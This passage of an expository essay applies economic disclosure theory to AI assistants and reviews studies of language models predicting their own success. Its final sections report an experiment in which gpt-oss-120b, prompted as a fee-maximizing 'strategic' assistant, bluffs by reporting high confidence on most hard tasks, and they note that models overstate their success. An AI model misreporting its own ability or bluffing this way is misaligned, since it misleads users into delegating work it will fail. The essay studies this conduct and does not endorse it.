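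*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) uses the further fact that this cutoff gives users the lowest possible expectation of a silent assistant. If half of all providers have results, users should expect 50% from a silent assistant when none of those providers hides its results, and also when all of them do. Every cutoff in between gives a lower figure, and the lowest is 41%, at the cutoff that providers actually use. The figure doesn't fall further because some silent providers are untested and have nothing to hide.

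### Costs of publishing and costs of hiding

The models so far assume that publishing and hiding evidence are both free. The economists Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) introduced the standard way of modeling a disclosure cost, which the sender incurs whenever it reveals its evidence. This can be the work of preparing and certifying a result, or what Verrecchia called a proprietary cost, as when a list of ingredients reveals a drink's recipe to competitors.

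A sender can also lose by hiding information. Kartik and colleagues mention auditors and whistleblowers who may expose a concealed fact, and people who simply dislike concealing things. They give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. If a sender loses something by disclosing and something by hiding, only the difference between the two losses matters.

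As expected, with p at 50%, a disclosure cost worth 5 percentage points of the user's esteem raises a single provider's cutoff from 0.41 to 0.47, and a concealment cost of the same size lowers it from 0.41 to 0.37.

### A second sender with evidence on the same question

Kartik and colleagues study senders who hold evidence about one shared yes-or-no question. For example, a hospital might want to know whether today's assistants can safely summarize patient records, and several providers may each have run a trial. Each sender has evidence with some probability, can withhold it but not falsify it, and wants the hospital's belief in "yes" to be as high as possible. The results also hold for senders who want it to be low. The formulas above still apply if t stands for the probability of "yes" given a sender's evidence.

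When messages cost nothing, adding a second sender does not change the first sender's cutoff. At the cutoff, publishing and staying silent lead the hospital to the same belief, so the second sender's message has the same effect in either case. The hospital benefits from hearing two senders, but neither sender discloses more because of the other.

Costs change this, and a simplified case shows why. In it, the second sender is replaced by an outside source that reveals the true answer half the time and is otherwise silent.

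| Cutoff of the first sender (p = 50%) | No cost | Disclosure cost of 0.05 | Concealment cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| With the outside source | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Suppose the sender with a disclosure cost has evidence that puts the probability of "yes" at 0.47. If nobody speaks, the hospital believes 0.42, which the sender considers 0.05 too low. Publishing would correct this at a cost of 0.05, so the sender is indifferent. With an outside source, the sender expects the truth to come out half the time, and expects the hospital's belief to average 0.47 when it does. This halves the expected shortfall from staying silent to 0.025, which is less than the cost of publishing. The sender will now publish only if silence would leave the hospital's belief 0.10 too low when the truth doesn't come out, which happens at a cutoff of 0.52.

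When concealment carries a penalty, a sender at the cutoff raises the hospital's estimate by staying silent. Its evidence supports 0.37, but the hospital believes 0.42. The sender expects the outside source to remove half of this gain, leaving too little to offset the penalty, so it discloses instead and the cutoff drops to 0.32.

Kartik and colleagues prove the same pattern for rivals that choose what to reveal. They use their earlier theorem that "information validates the prior", which means roughly that a person expects new evidence to move someone else's opinion toward his own. The more a rival reveals, the stronger the effect. One sender's openness therefore makes the others less open under a disclosure cost and more open under a concealment cost. This happens even when the two senders want the hospital to believe opposite things, so it isn't ordinary free riding.

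### How an extra sender can do harm

When senders face disclosure costs, a hospital that adds a second sender gains a new source but hears less from the old one. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the loss is larger than the gain. The decision-maker initially considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. Each sender has evidence 80% of the time, and that evidence either settles the question or puts the probability of "yes" at 70% or 30%. The disclosure cost is 0.36.

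A single sender who favors "yes" publishes both conclusive evidence for it and the 70% evidence, because publishing the 70% evidence is worth 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34, while silence would leave the decision-maker's belief in "yes" at 0.31. With a second sender who favors "no", that belief is 0.50 if both stay silent. The second sender only occasionally has proof that would lower it to zero, so the first expects 0.46 from withholding the 70% evidence and withholds it. In the only equilibrium, both senders publish only conclusive proof.

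The decision-maker's average squared error is 0.25 with no information, 0.1864 with one sender and 0.19 with two. Raising the disclosure cost to 0.38 can remove the harm from adding the second sender, because there is then an equilibrium in which the second sender never publishes and the first goes back to publishing its 70% evidence.

The harm in this example is only about 2% and requires a very high cost of disclosure, but it refutes the general claim that another interested party can only make a decision-maker better informed. In this model, that claim holds when messages are free or when hiding is costly. A rule that makes hidden test results likely to come out would thus have a second benefit where providers hold separate evidence on a shared question, because each provider's openness would then put pressure on the others.

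These results depend on each sender's evidence being a separate draw. If two providers may hold the same test result, both want the receiver's belief to be high, and publishing is free, either one can publish what the other withholds. They behave like a single sender who has evidence more often. If each has the result half the time, at least one of them has it 75% of the time, and the cutoff in the uniform example falls from 0.41 to 0.33. If they want opposite beliefs, each hides more than it would alone. Kartik and colleagues also assume that a sender's payoff rises linearly with the receiver's belief, which is not true of a provider that earns nothing unless the user picks it. They show that other payoffs can reverse the effects of costs.

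### Competing to be chosen

Each assistant mostly gives users information about itself. A user learns little about one provider's success rate on contracts from another's, but each rate affects which provider gets the job.

Suppose a user picks the assistant she expects to do best, and each assistant's success rate is an independent draw. If publishing is free, adding rivals again leaves the cutoff at 0.41. Each provider wants the user's estimate of its success rate to be as high as possible, and what others publish doesn't change what she infers when it publishes nothing. Competition increased disclosure in Sheth's experiment, so the participants responded to a pressure that this calculation leaves out.

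When disclosure is costly, the number of rivals affects which providers disclose. Suppose every provider has a test result, publishing it costs 5% of what the job is worth, and providers with success rates below a cutoff s stay silent. A provider at the cutoff that publishes gets the job only if all its rivals are below s, which for N providers has probability s^(N−1). If it stays silent, it has a 1/N chance of being picked in those same cases. At the cutoff, the gain from publishing equals the cost, so s^(N−1) × (1 − 1/N) = 0.05. The cutoff is 10% with two providers, 50% with five, and 73% with ten, because with more rivals a middling result is too unlikely to win to justify the cost of publishing it.

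This agrees with *Competing for Attention in Financial Markets*, in which Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone model firms that compete for attention as if in a tournament. In their model, fiercer competition for the prize makes voluntary disclosure less likely, and a perfectly competitive market is the least transparent. The silence may not hurt the user much if she only wants the best assistant. In the example with five providers, she fails to find it only when all five are below 50%, which happens about 3% of the time. The silence does hurt her if she needs a second choice or wants to know how bad her current assistant is.

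In *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) ask how much a receiver can lose in such a contest. They mention querying several self-interested AI agents as a recent application. Unlike Dye's senders, theirs commit to a disclosure rule before they know their own quality. For example, a provider might enter its assistant for an exam after choosing how strict the exam should be, knowing that the organizers will publish the outcome. The receiver knows every rule, sees the outcomes and chooses the candidates that look best.

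Their opening example has N candidates, each of which has quality 1 with probability 1/N and is otherwise worthless. With ten candidates, a user who knows nothing about them picks a good one 10% of the time. If she knew every candidate's quality, she would pick a good one whenever there was one, which is 65% of the time.

Full disclosure by everyone is not stable. If nine candidates reveal their quality, the tenth does better by revealing nothing. The user then thinks it has a 10% chance of being good and picks it whenever the other nine are bad, which happens 39% of the time. If it also revealed its quality, it would win only 10% of the time. Total silence isn't stable either. A candidate can adopt an exam that it fails very rarely, and only when it is bad. Passing raises the user's estimate slightly above 10%, which is enough to beat nine silent rivals almost every time.

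The stable outcome is a mixture in which a candidate that the user thinks has probability v of being good wins with probability v. No candidate can then gain by changing its rule, because the user's estimates of it must average 10% under any rule, which makes its chance of winning 10% too. With ten candidates, the user ends up with a good one about 53% of the time. As the number of candidates grows, this falls toward 50% while the figure for full information falls toward 63%, so full information would be about 1.26 times as good.

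Banerjee and colleagues prove that this ratio cannot exceed 11 + 5√5, or about 22.2, in any equilibrium. The bound holds for any number of candidates, even if some are more likely to be good than others and the user picks several. The worst case they found has a ratio of 2, and they prove a limit of 4 when identical candidates compete for a single place.

The argument for the limit of 4 starts with a candidate that wins with probability 1/N or less, as at least one of the N must. That candidate could switch to a pass-or-fail exam that it passes only if its quality is in the top 2/N of what is possible. If all its rivals looked worse than a pass more than half the time, it would now win with a probability above 1/N, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium. In equilibrium, then, the chosen candidate must look at least as good as the average candidate in the top 2/N at least half the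 time. That average is at least half of the average for the top 1/N, which is the most that full information could deliver. The chosen candidate's average quality is therefore at least a quarter of that maximum.

A factor of 22 is a weak guarantee, since the user could still get less than 5% of the attainable quality. But the limit does not grow with the number of rivals, whereas a user with no information can lose more with each rival added. The guarantee requires that no candidate's quality is negative, and without this condition the ratio has no limit. The condition can fail, because an assistant that garbles a contract can be worse than no assistant. The guarantee also requires that providers stick to their rules. If a provider can cancel publication after seeing its result, Dye's model applies instead.

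### Rivals that prefer not to be compared

All of these models leave out prices. *Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that when rivals set prices, competition can prevent full disclosure even if disclosing costs nothing, and only the better firms might choose to disclose. Dranove and Jin explain that disclosure may intensify price competition, which can hurt a firm more than seeming worse than it is.

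A standard pricing example shows how. Suppose a perfect assistant is worth between $0 and $100 a month to different users, with every amount equally common, and an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time is worth 80% as much to each user. One provider is known to have a perfect assistant. The other provider's assistant succeeds 80% of the time. Serving users costs neither provider anything.

| | Users know the second assistant's rate is 80% | Users believe it is 50% |
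|---|---|---|
| Price of the perfect assistant | $12.50 | $28.57 |
| Price of the second assistant | $5.00 | $7.14 |
| Monthly revenue of the first provider, per 100 potential users | $781 | $1,633 |
| Monthly revenue of the second provider, per 100 potential users | $156 | $204 |

If users take silence to mean about 50%, the second provider earns almost a third more by hiding a result better than that. Looking worse makes it a less direct competitor, so neither provider has to cut its price as far, and users pay more while having less information. Board therefore finds that a disclosure law can benefit consumers at the firms' expense, although earlier theory suggested such laws were unnecessary.

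Other models of rivals with different products give conflicting results on the effect of competition. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009) predicts that when products also differ by taste and disclosure is costly, two competing firms will disclose less than they would as a cartel. *Horizontal Product Differentiation* (Janssen and Teteryanikova) finds that competition restores unraveling when products differ only by taste. In *Competitive Disclosure of Multiple Product Attributes* (Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues, 2022), two firms whose products each have two quality attributes reveal everything if disclosure is free and only some information otherwise.

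Board's reason for silence applies only if prices respond to what users believe about quality. It would be weak for assistants that are free to use, and stronger where providers bid against each other for a company's business. In Dye's model the weakest providers hide their quality, while in the pricing example a good provider does so because its quality is too close to a better rival's.

### Choosing not to know

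Providers can influence Dye's p because they decide which tests to run. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) analyzes sellers who make this decision. According to Dranove and Jin, its main result is that a law requiring disclosure may lead sellers to collect less information when collecting it is costly. For example, a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings.

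The uniform example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose running a test is as bad for a provider as losing 5 percentage points of users' esteem, and users can't see whether it has run one. If the law requires providers to publish every result, users know that a provider that publishes nothing has not run the test, so they expect a rate of 50% from its assistant. A provider that runs the test will also get 50% on average, since its rate is as likely to be above 50% as below, so testing leaves it 5 points worse off on average. As a result, no provider tests, and users learn nothing.

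Without the law, a provider can test and keep a bad result to itself. If users believe that half of all providers have tested, they value a silent provider at 41. A provider that tests will publish any result above 41 and hide the rest, which earns it 59 on average, or 54 after paying for the test. That is more than the 41 it would earn by not testing, so the option to hide a bad result makes the test worth buying. As more providers test, users value silent ones less, which pushes the rest to test too, until all of them have tested and users can work out even the hidden results.

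Polinsky and Shavell (2012) make the same point about product risks. If disclosure duties discourage enough research and testing, firms will have little to disclose. The example above exaggerates the danger for AI assistants, because their developers also run tests to improve them. The tests most at risk are those that would mainly produce an unflattering number, such as how often an assistant invents a legal citation.

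Providers that do test may still choose a test from which users learn little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who start out uninformed and choose both the test and what to disclose. They conclude that simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market. A regulator could help by raising the standard for a pass.

Requiring the test itself, not just disclosure of existing results, removes the advantage of ignorance. Myers, Puller and West, in *Effects of Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets*, studied a rule that made home sellers give buyers a certified energy audit. Many sellers apparently hadn't known how efficient their homes were. Under the rule, energy efficiency affected sale prices more than it did for similar homes nearby, and owners invested more in saving energy.

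## Can a language model know what to report? Tests of models predicting their own success

Disclosure theory assumes that a sender with evidence knows what the evidence shows, but a language model may not be able to estimate its own success rate well enough to reveal or conceal it. A provider that has never tested its assistant on contract work could easily ask the assistant how well it would do and get a number for any task, but that number may be unreliable.

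In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models predict their own success on programming tasks. The models had no customer to persuade and got no reward for a high estimate, so the results show how wrong self-reports can be even when no one rewards a model for being trusted.

### Overconfidence and ranking

A model can overestimate how often it will succeed, fail to tell the tasks it can do from the ones it can't, or both. Suppose two models attempt the same four tasks, and both solve only the first two.

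| Task | Outcome for both models | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | solved | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | failed | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | failed | 80% | 50% |

Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. Model A's estimates average 87.5% and it solves 50% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 37.5 points. Model B is not overconfident.

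The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Model A rates both solved tasks above both failed ones, so its AUROC is 1, the best possible. Model B gives every task the same estimate, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

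Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a user decide which of the four tasks to delegate. Model A's estimates help if she knows from experience to delegate only tasks rated 90% or higher. But if she uses the estimates to compare the two models, A appears far better than B, although they perform equally well.

### Predictions before any work

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task and asked for the probability that it would solve the task in one attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt every task. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't work out the solution before giving its estimate.

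Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested was overconfident, but most could rank tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC, which measures this ranking ability, appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. However, most Claude models ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

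### Nine contracts

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, while declining cost nothing. Before each decision the model estimated its chance of success, and after each accepted contract it learned the outcome. The model could still see all earlier contracts and results.

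The tasks came from a set that all the original models could solve and a set that none of them could. Each model worked through nine contracts in all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Half of the contracts overall were therefore solvable, so a model would break even by accepting everything or by declining everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

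Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though about half its attempts kept failing.

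The improvement came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since most models' ability to rank tasks improved only slightly. Moderate ranking ability is enough to make selectivity profitable. If a model accepts 70% of the contracts it can fulfill and 30% of those it can't, it earns 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20, or 20 cents per contract offered. The prompt also helped by telling models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A user's assistant may not receive that advice or the results of its past attempts.

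Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fit their stated estimates. They found that each model accepted a contract almost exactly when its estimate exceeded some threshold, which could depend on how much money it had made so far. At the threshold, accepting and declining must be equally attractive. If p is the threshold, w is current profit and u measures how much the model values a given profit, this means

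p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 80%, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The equation then gives u(−1) = −4, so the model acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were cautious in this sense, and all preferred more profit to less. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

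### Estimates during longer tasks

A model might judge its chances of success better once it has started work. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported problem in real software. The model could run up to 70 commands and gave a new estimate after each one. The researchers told it in the prompt that the accuracy of its estimates mattered, rather than its success at the task.

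All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly grew more confident on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their ranking. But they also slowly grew more confident on tasks they would fail. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

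The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. Most models tested in 2026 are still overconfident, although a few recent Claude models underestimate themselves.

The closest follow-up, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. In another version, the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs in the code first.

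| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the ranking, and may have made it slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence. Looking for bugs made the estimates more realistic. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code, so subtracting a fixed number of points would have worked about as well.

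Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a wide gap between a model's estimates and its results in research mathematics too. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed the ones already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it settled nine, or 10%. The estimates still helped to show which conjectures it was more likely to settle, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

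Part of this gap comes from letting the model choose the problems. The conjectures it rates most promising will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. A provider that asks its model which skills to advertise would get a list with the same bias.

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the tasks are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 older models and found them overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their estimates averaged 34%, but only about 10% of the guesses were that close. If a model's estimates respond only weakly to difficulty, it will look much more overconfident on open conjectures than on a benchmark it mostly passes.

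Comparing models on the same tasks is therefore more informative. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) did this for GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Before starting, the models estimated their chance of completing tasks on a computer's command line. Each average estimate below is the model's success rate plus the overconfidence the paper reports for it.

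| | Success rate, easier benchmark | Average estimate | Success rate, harder benchmark | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2, the strongest model, was the least overconfident, but its high success rate also left the least room for overestimation. On the easier benchmark, it overestimated its success rate by 13 points out of a possible 27, while Tmax-9B overestimated its own by 22 out of a possible 45. Both overestimates were about half the maximum, so the smaller gap may not mean that GLM-5.2 is better at predicting its own success.

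The evidence on whether the Claude trend has continued is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence level on 200 multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 underestimated itself on all four types of question. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had models rebuild existing programs and then guess their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes guessing in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. The newer Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. The wording and timing of the question changed between the older and newer models, which may account for some of the difference.

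### Honest mistakes that look like inflation

An assistant that overstates its success rate may be deceiving the user by reporting something it doesn't believe, or it may be mistaken about its own ability. A user who is told "90%" and sees the assistant succeed 60% of the time can't tell which has happened, but she has delegated too much either way.

The contract experiment suggests a way to test whether a model's high estimates are sincere or inflated. If a model claimed a 90% chance of success but turned down bets that would be worth taking at those odds, the refusal would suggest that the claim was insincere. Barkan and colleagues found that the models they tested acted on their stated estimates, which is some evidence that the high estimates were sincere.

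Penalties for lying don't correct sincere mistakes, and charging for failures may not correct them at first either. Suppose an assistant earns $1 for each success and pays $3 for each failure. If it believes its success rate is 90%, it expects to earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = $0.60 per task and accepts the work. If its true rate is 60%, it loses 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = $0.60 per task. The charge moves the cost of the mistake from the user to whoever pays the charge. That gives the provider a reason to measure the true rate, but the provider still has to measure it.

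Users could correct for overconfidence if all assistants were overconfident by the same amount, but Suvarna and colleagues found that the amount varies between models. Qwen3.5-9B solved fewer tasks than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks but gave higher average estimates, so a user who compared these two small models by their self-reports would pick the worse one. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Cheap-talk theory predicts that strong and weak senders who exaggerate will give the same report, which is called pooling, but neither model had a reason to exaggerate here.

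A provider can also raise its assistant's self-estimates without intending to. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models, including GPT-4o, to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models expressed more confidence as experts, although their accuracy was about the same. Providers often begin an assistant's instructions by calling it an expert, which could by itself inflate the confidence that models like these report to users.

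### What feedback and better questions can fix

Changing how a model is asked to assess itself can make its self-report more useful. Xu and colleagues found that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence on hard questions. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate several aspects of their own performance. A model's rating of the effort a task took, or of its own ability, often predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. Effort ratings worked best for tasks that required reasoning.

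Showing a model its own record can help more. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests a method in which a model finishes a task and states its confidence. The system then finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model was about as confident, and calculates how often it succeeded. The model reads this record and revises its estimate, and the system averages the revised estimate with the past success rate. If a model says it is 90% confident on a kind of task it gets right 60% of the time, this process lowers the estimate.

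The gains were large where models' estimates of their own success had been poor. On AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the AUROC of Qwen3.5-397B rose from 0.58 to 0.84, and the typical gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 40 points to 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where its estimates were already fairly good. The models make these estimates after finishing the work, so the estimates are more useful for deciding whether to accept a result than for deciding whether to delegate the task.

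The record also has to come from a source other than the model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true grades with those of a separate AI judge that was right about 91% of the time, and most of the benefit remained. When the model graded its own past work, the method did worse than with no grades at all, because the model marked its most confident mistakes as successes.

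## An assistant paid for being trusted: the Confidence Game

The overconfident models in the contract and coding experiments gained nothing from a high estimate, but a commercial assistant usually does, because a confident report gets it the task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this incentive separately from honest error. It models an assistant that knows its exact chance of success on every task but can misreport it to a user who pays only if she hands the task over.

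### A fee, easy tasks and hard tasks

The user has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the assistant a fee to try. She owes the fee even if the assistant fails. Some tasks are easy for the assistant and others are hard, and only the assistant knows which. Before she decides, the assistant reports either a high or a low chance of success.

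An honest assistant always reports the truth, while a strategic one sends whichever report it expects to earn the most fees over the two rounds. The user knows how common honest assistants are but not whether hers is honest. She is also unsure of its ability, meaning how often its tasks turn out to be easy. She sees whether it succeeds only if she delegates, so an assistant she turns down has no record for that round.

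Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her, she values the effort of doing it herself at 6, and the fee is 2. The assistant succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Doing the task herself leaves her with 4. Delegating leaves her with 10p − 2 on average, where p is the chance of success, so she should delegate only if p is at least 0.6. On average, delegating leaves her with 7 for an easy task and 1 for a hard one.

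Suppose 40% of tasks are easy and strategic assistants always report a high chance of success. Out of 100 tasks, the 40 easy ones produce true high reports. If a third of assistants are honest, the other two thirds bluff on 40 of the 60 hard tasks, so a high report is equally likely to be true or false. The average success rate after a high report is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, just enough for her to delegate. If fewer than a third are honest, she should ignore the report and do everything herself. Strategic assistants can therefore profit from bluffing only if enough assistants are honest.

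### Why assumed honesty invites bluffing

If the user believes that every assistant tells the truth, she takes a high report to mean an easy task. Even easy tasks fail 10% of the time, so she blames any failure on bad luck. A strategic assistant with a hard task can then report a high chance of success, collect the fee, and keep her trust when it fails. Because her belief means there is no penalty for lying, strategic assistants will lie, and the belief can't stay correct for long.

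In the last round, a strategic assistant has no future business to protect, so it has even less reason to be truthful. Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic assistants is not an equilibrium in either round. The first-round proof requires that the two sides never end up in a last round that leaves both worse off than another available outcome. Without this restriction, a user could sustain honesty by refusing to delegate in the last round even when delegating would benefit both.

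An assistant has separate reputations for honesty and ability, and a single report can raise one while lowering the other. In the version that Arghal and colleagues tested, able assistants find 80% of tasks easy and less able ones 20%. If a user gives even odds on both honesty and ability and expects every strategic assistant to bluff, a low report convinces her that the assistant is honest, because she expects only honest assistants to send one. But it also cuts her belief that the assistant is able from 50% to 20%.

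### How much trust a failure destroys

Whether bluffing is risky depends on how much trust the assistant starts with. In the example, suppose all assistants have the same ability, so the user is unsure only about their honesty and expects strategic ones to bluff every time. An honest assistant reports a high chance of success and then fails on 4% of all tasks, compared with 46% for an assistant that always bluffs. A failure after such a report is therefore strong evidence of bluffing, though not proof.

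A success after a high report also makes the user slightly more suspicious of the assistant, because strategic assistants send high reports for all tasks and honest ones for only 40%. The table shows whether the user would still act on a high report in the second round.

| Chance of honesty before the first report | After a success | After a failure | Name of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | never delegates in the first place | never delegates in the first place | distrust |
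| 33–43% | no | no | exposed |
| 43–85% | yes | no | fragile |
| Above 85% | yes | yes | robust |

In the robust region, a strategic assistant bluffs on every hard task, since even a failure won't cost it the next fee. In the exposed region, a bluff always costs it the next fee, so it bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

In the fragile region, an assistant that bluffs on a hard task is certain to earn the current fee but has a 70% chance of losing the next one. It therefore bluffs every time only if it values the current fee at least 70% as much as the next. Arghal and colleagues call this minimum ratio the myopia threshold. In general, it equals the chance of failing at a hard task.

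A more patient assistant in the fragile region bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. If it never bluffed, the user would excuse every failure, so it could start bluffing without penalty, but if it bluffed on every hard task, a failure would be too damaging. It therefore bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user exactly undecided about trusting it again. In the example, this rate is 10% of hard tasks if the user initially believes that half of assistants are honest, 19% if she believes 60% are, and 67% if she believes 80% are. More initial trust leads to more bluffing because the user is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck.

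Making such an assistant even more patient doesn't change how often it bluffs, but the user forgives failures more often. When the assistant's ability is uncertain, a truthful low report can make it look less able and lose it the next job. In those cases, strategic assistants bluff more than the rates above suggest.

### When it pays to look incapable

An assistant that expects to fail might prefer that the user turn it down, because she would then never see it fail. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work by Camara and Dupuis on experts who advise against action for a similar reason. Those experts care only about their reputation, whereas an assistant that talks the user out of delegating also gives up a fee, so it needs a stronger reason to do so.

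The model does have equilibria with under-reporting, but they are strange. The user reads the reports backwards, so she tends to delegate after a low report. Strategic assistants report a low chance of success on every easy task and a high chance on some hard ones, which helps them avoid some of the tasks they would probably fail.

Honest assistants make this hard to sustain, because they always report a high chance of success on easy tasks. If 20% of assistants are honest, the strategic ones have to report a high chance on at least a quarter of their hard tasks before a low report becomes the better sign. If half or more are honest, no such equilibrium exists, whatever the fee, the effort or the value of the task. It is hard to imagine customers preferring an assistant that says it will probably fail, so inflation seems the more realistic danger.

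### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the assistant's position. They told it whether its true chance of success was 85% or 15% and asked it to report one of those two numbers. They also told it how much the user trusted its honesty and ability, and how much weight to put on the current round's fee. They paired each of 25 combinations of trust in honesty and ability with four different weights on the fee, which made 100 states. In each state, the model made 20 decisions with an easy task and 20 with a hard one, for about 4,000 in all.

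The assistant reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. The rate for hard tasks was at least 50% in 75 of the 100 states and reached 90% in the most extreme state. In these experiments, the current fee must make up about 46% of the total weight to reach the myopia threshold, so only the last column below exceeds the threshold.

| High reports on hard tasks, by weight on the current round | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
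|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region, theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust region, gpt-oss-120b | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Fragile region, theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Fragile region, gpt-oss-120b | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The model bluffed more once the current fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts for the fragile region. But its bluffing also increased in the robust region, where the theory predicts it would bluff every time. In both regions, when the theory predicted bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed less often than that.

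The model seems to have held back because it underestimated the user's trust, and there is little sign that it was reluctant to mislead her. Before each decision, it estimated the fees it would earn from either report. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, these estimates implied only a 68% chance that she would. When the next fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half of that fee. When its estimates favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

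Arghal and colleagues told the model to maximize its fees, called it "STRATEGIC" and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The result therefore shows that gpt-oss-120b will inflate its confidence when given that goal, but not that an ordinary assistant would adopt the goal unprompted. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt. In a subset of 20 states, the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when it was told that it had low ability.

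### The same incentive with real questions

In the main experiment, the model was given its chance of success. A second experiment used multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, so the model had to estimate its chance of being right. It answered each question once with no mention of a game and once as the strategic assistant.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
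| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
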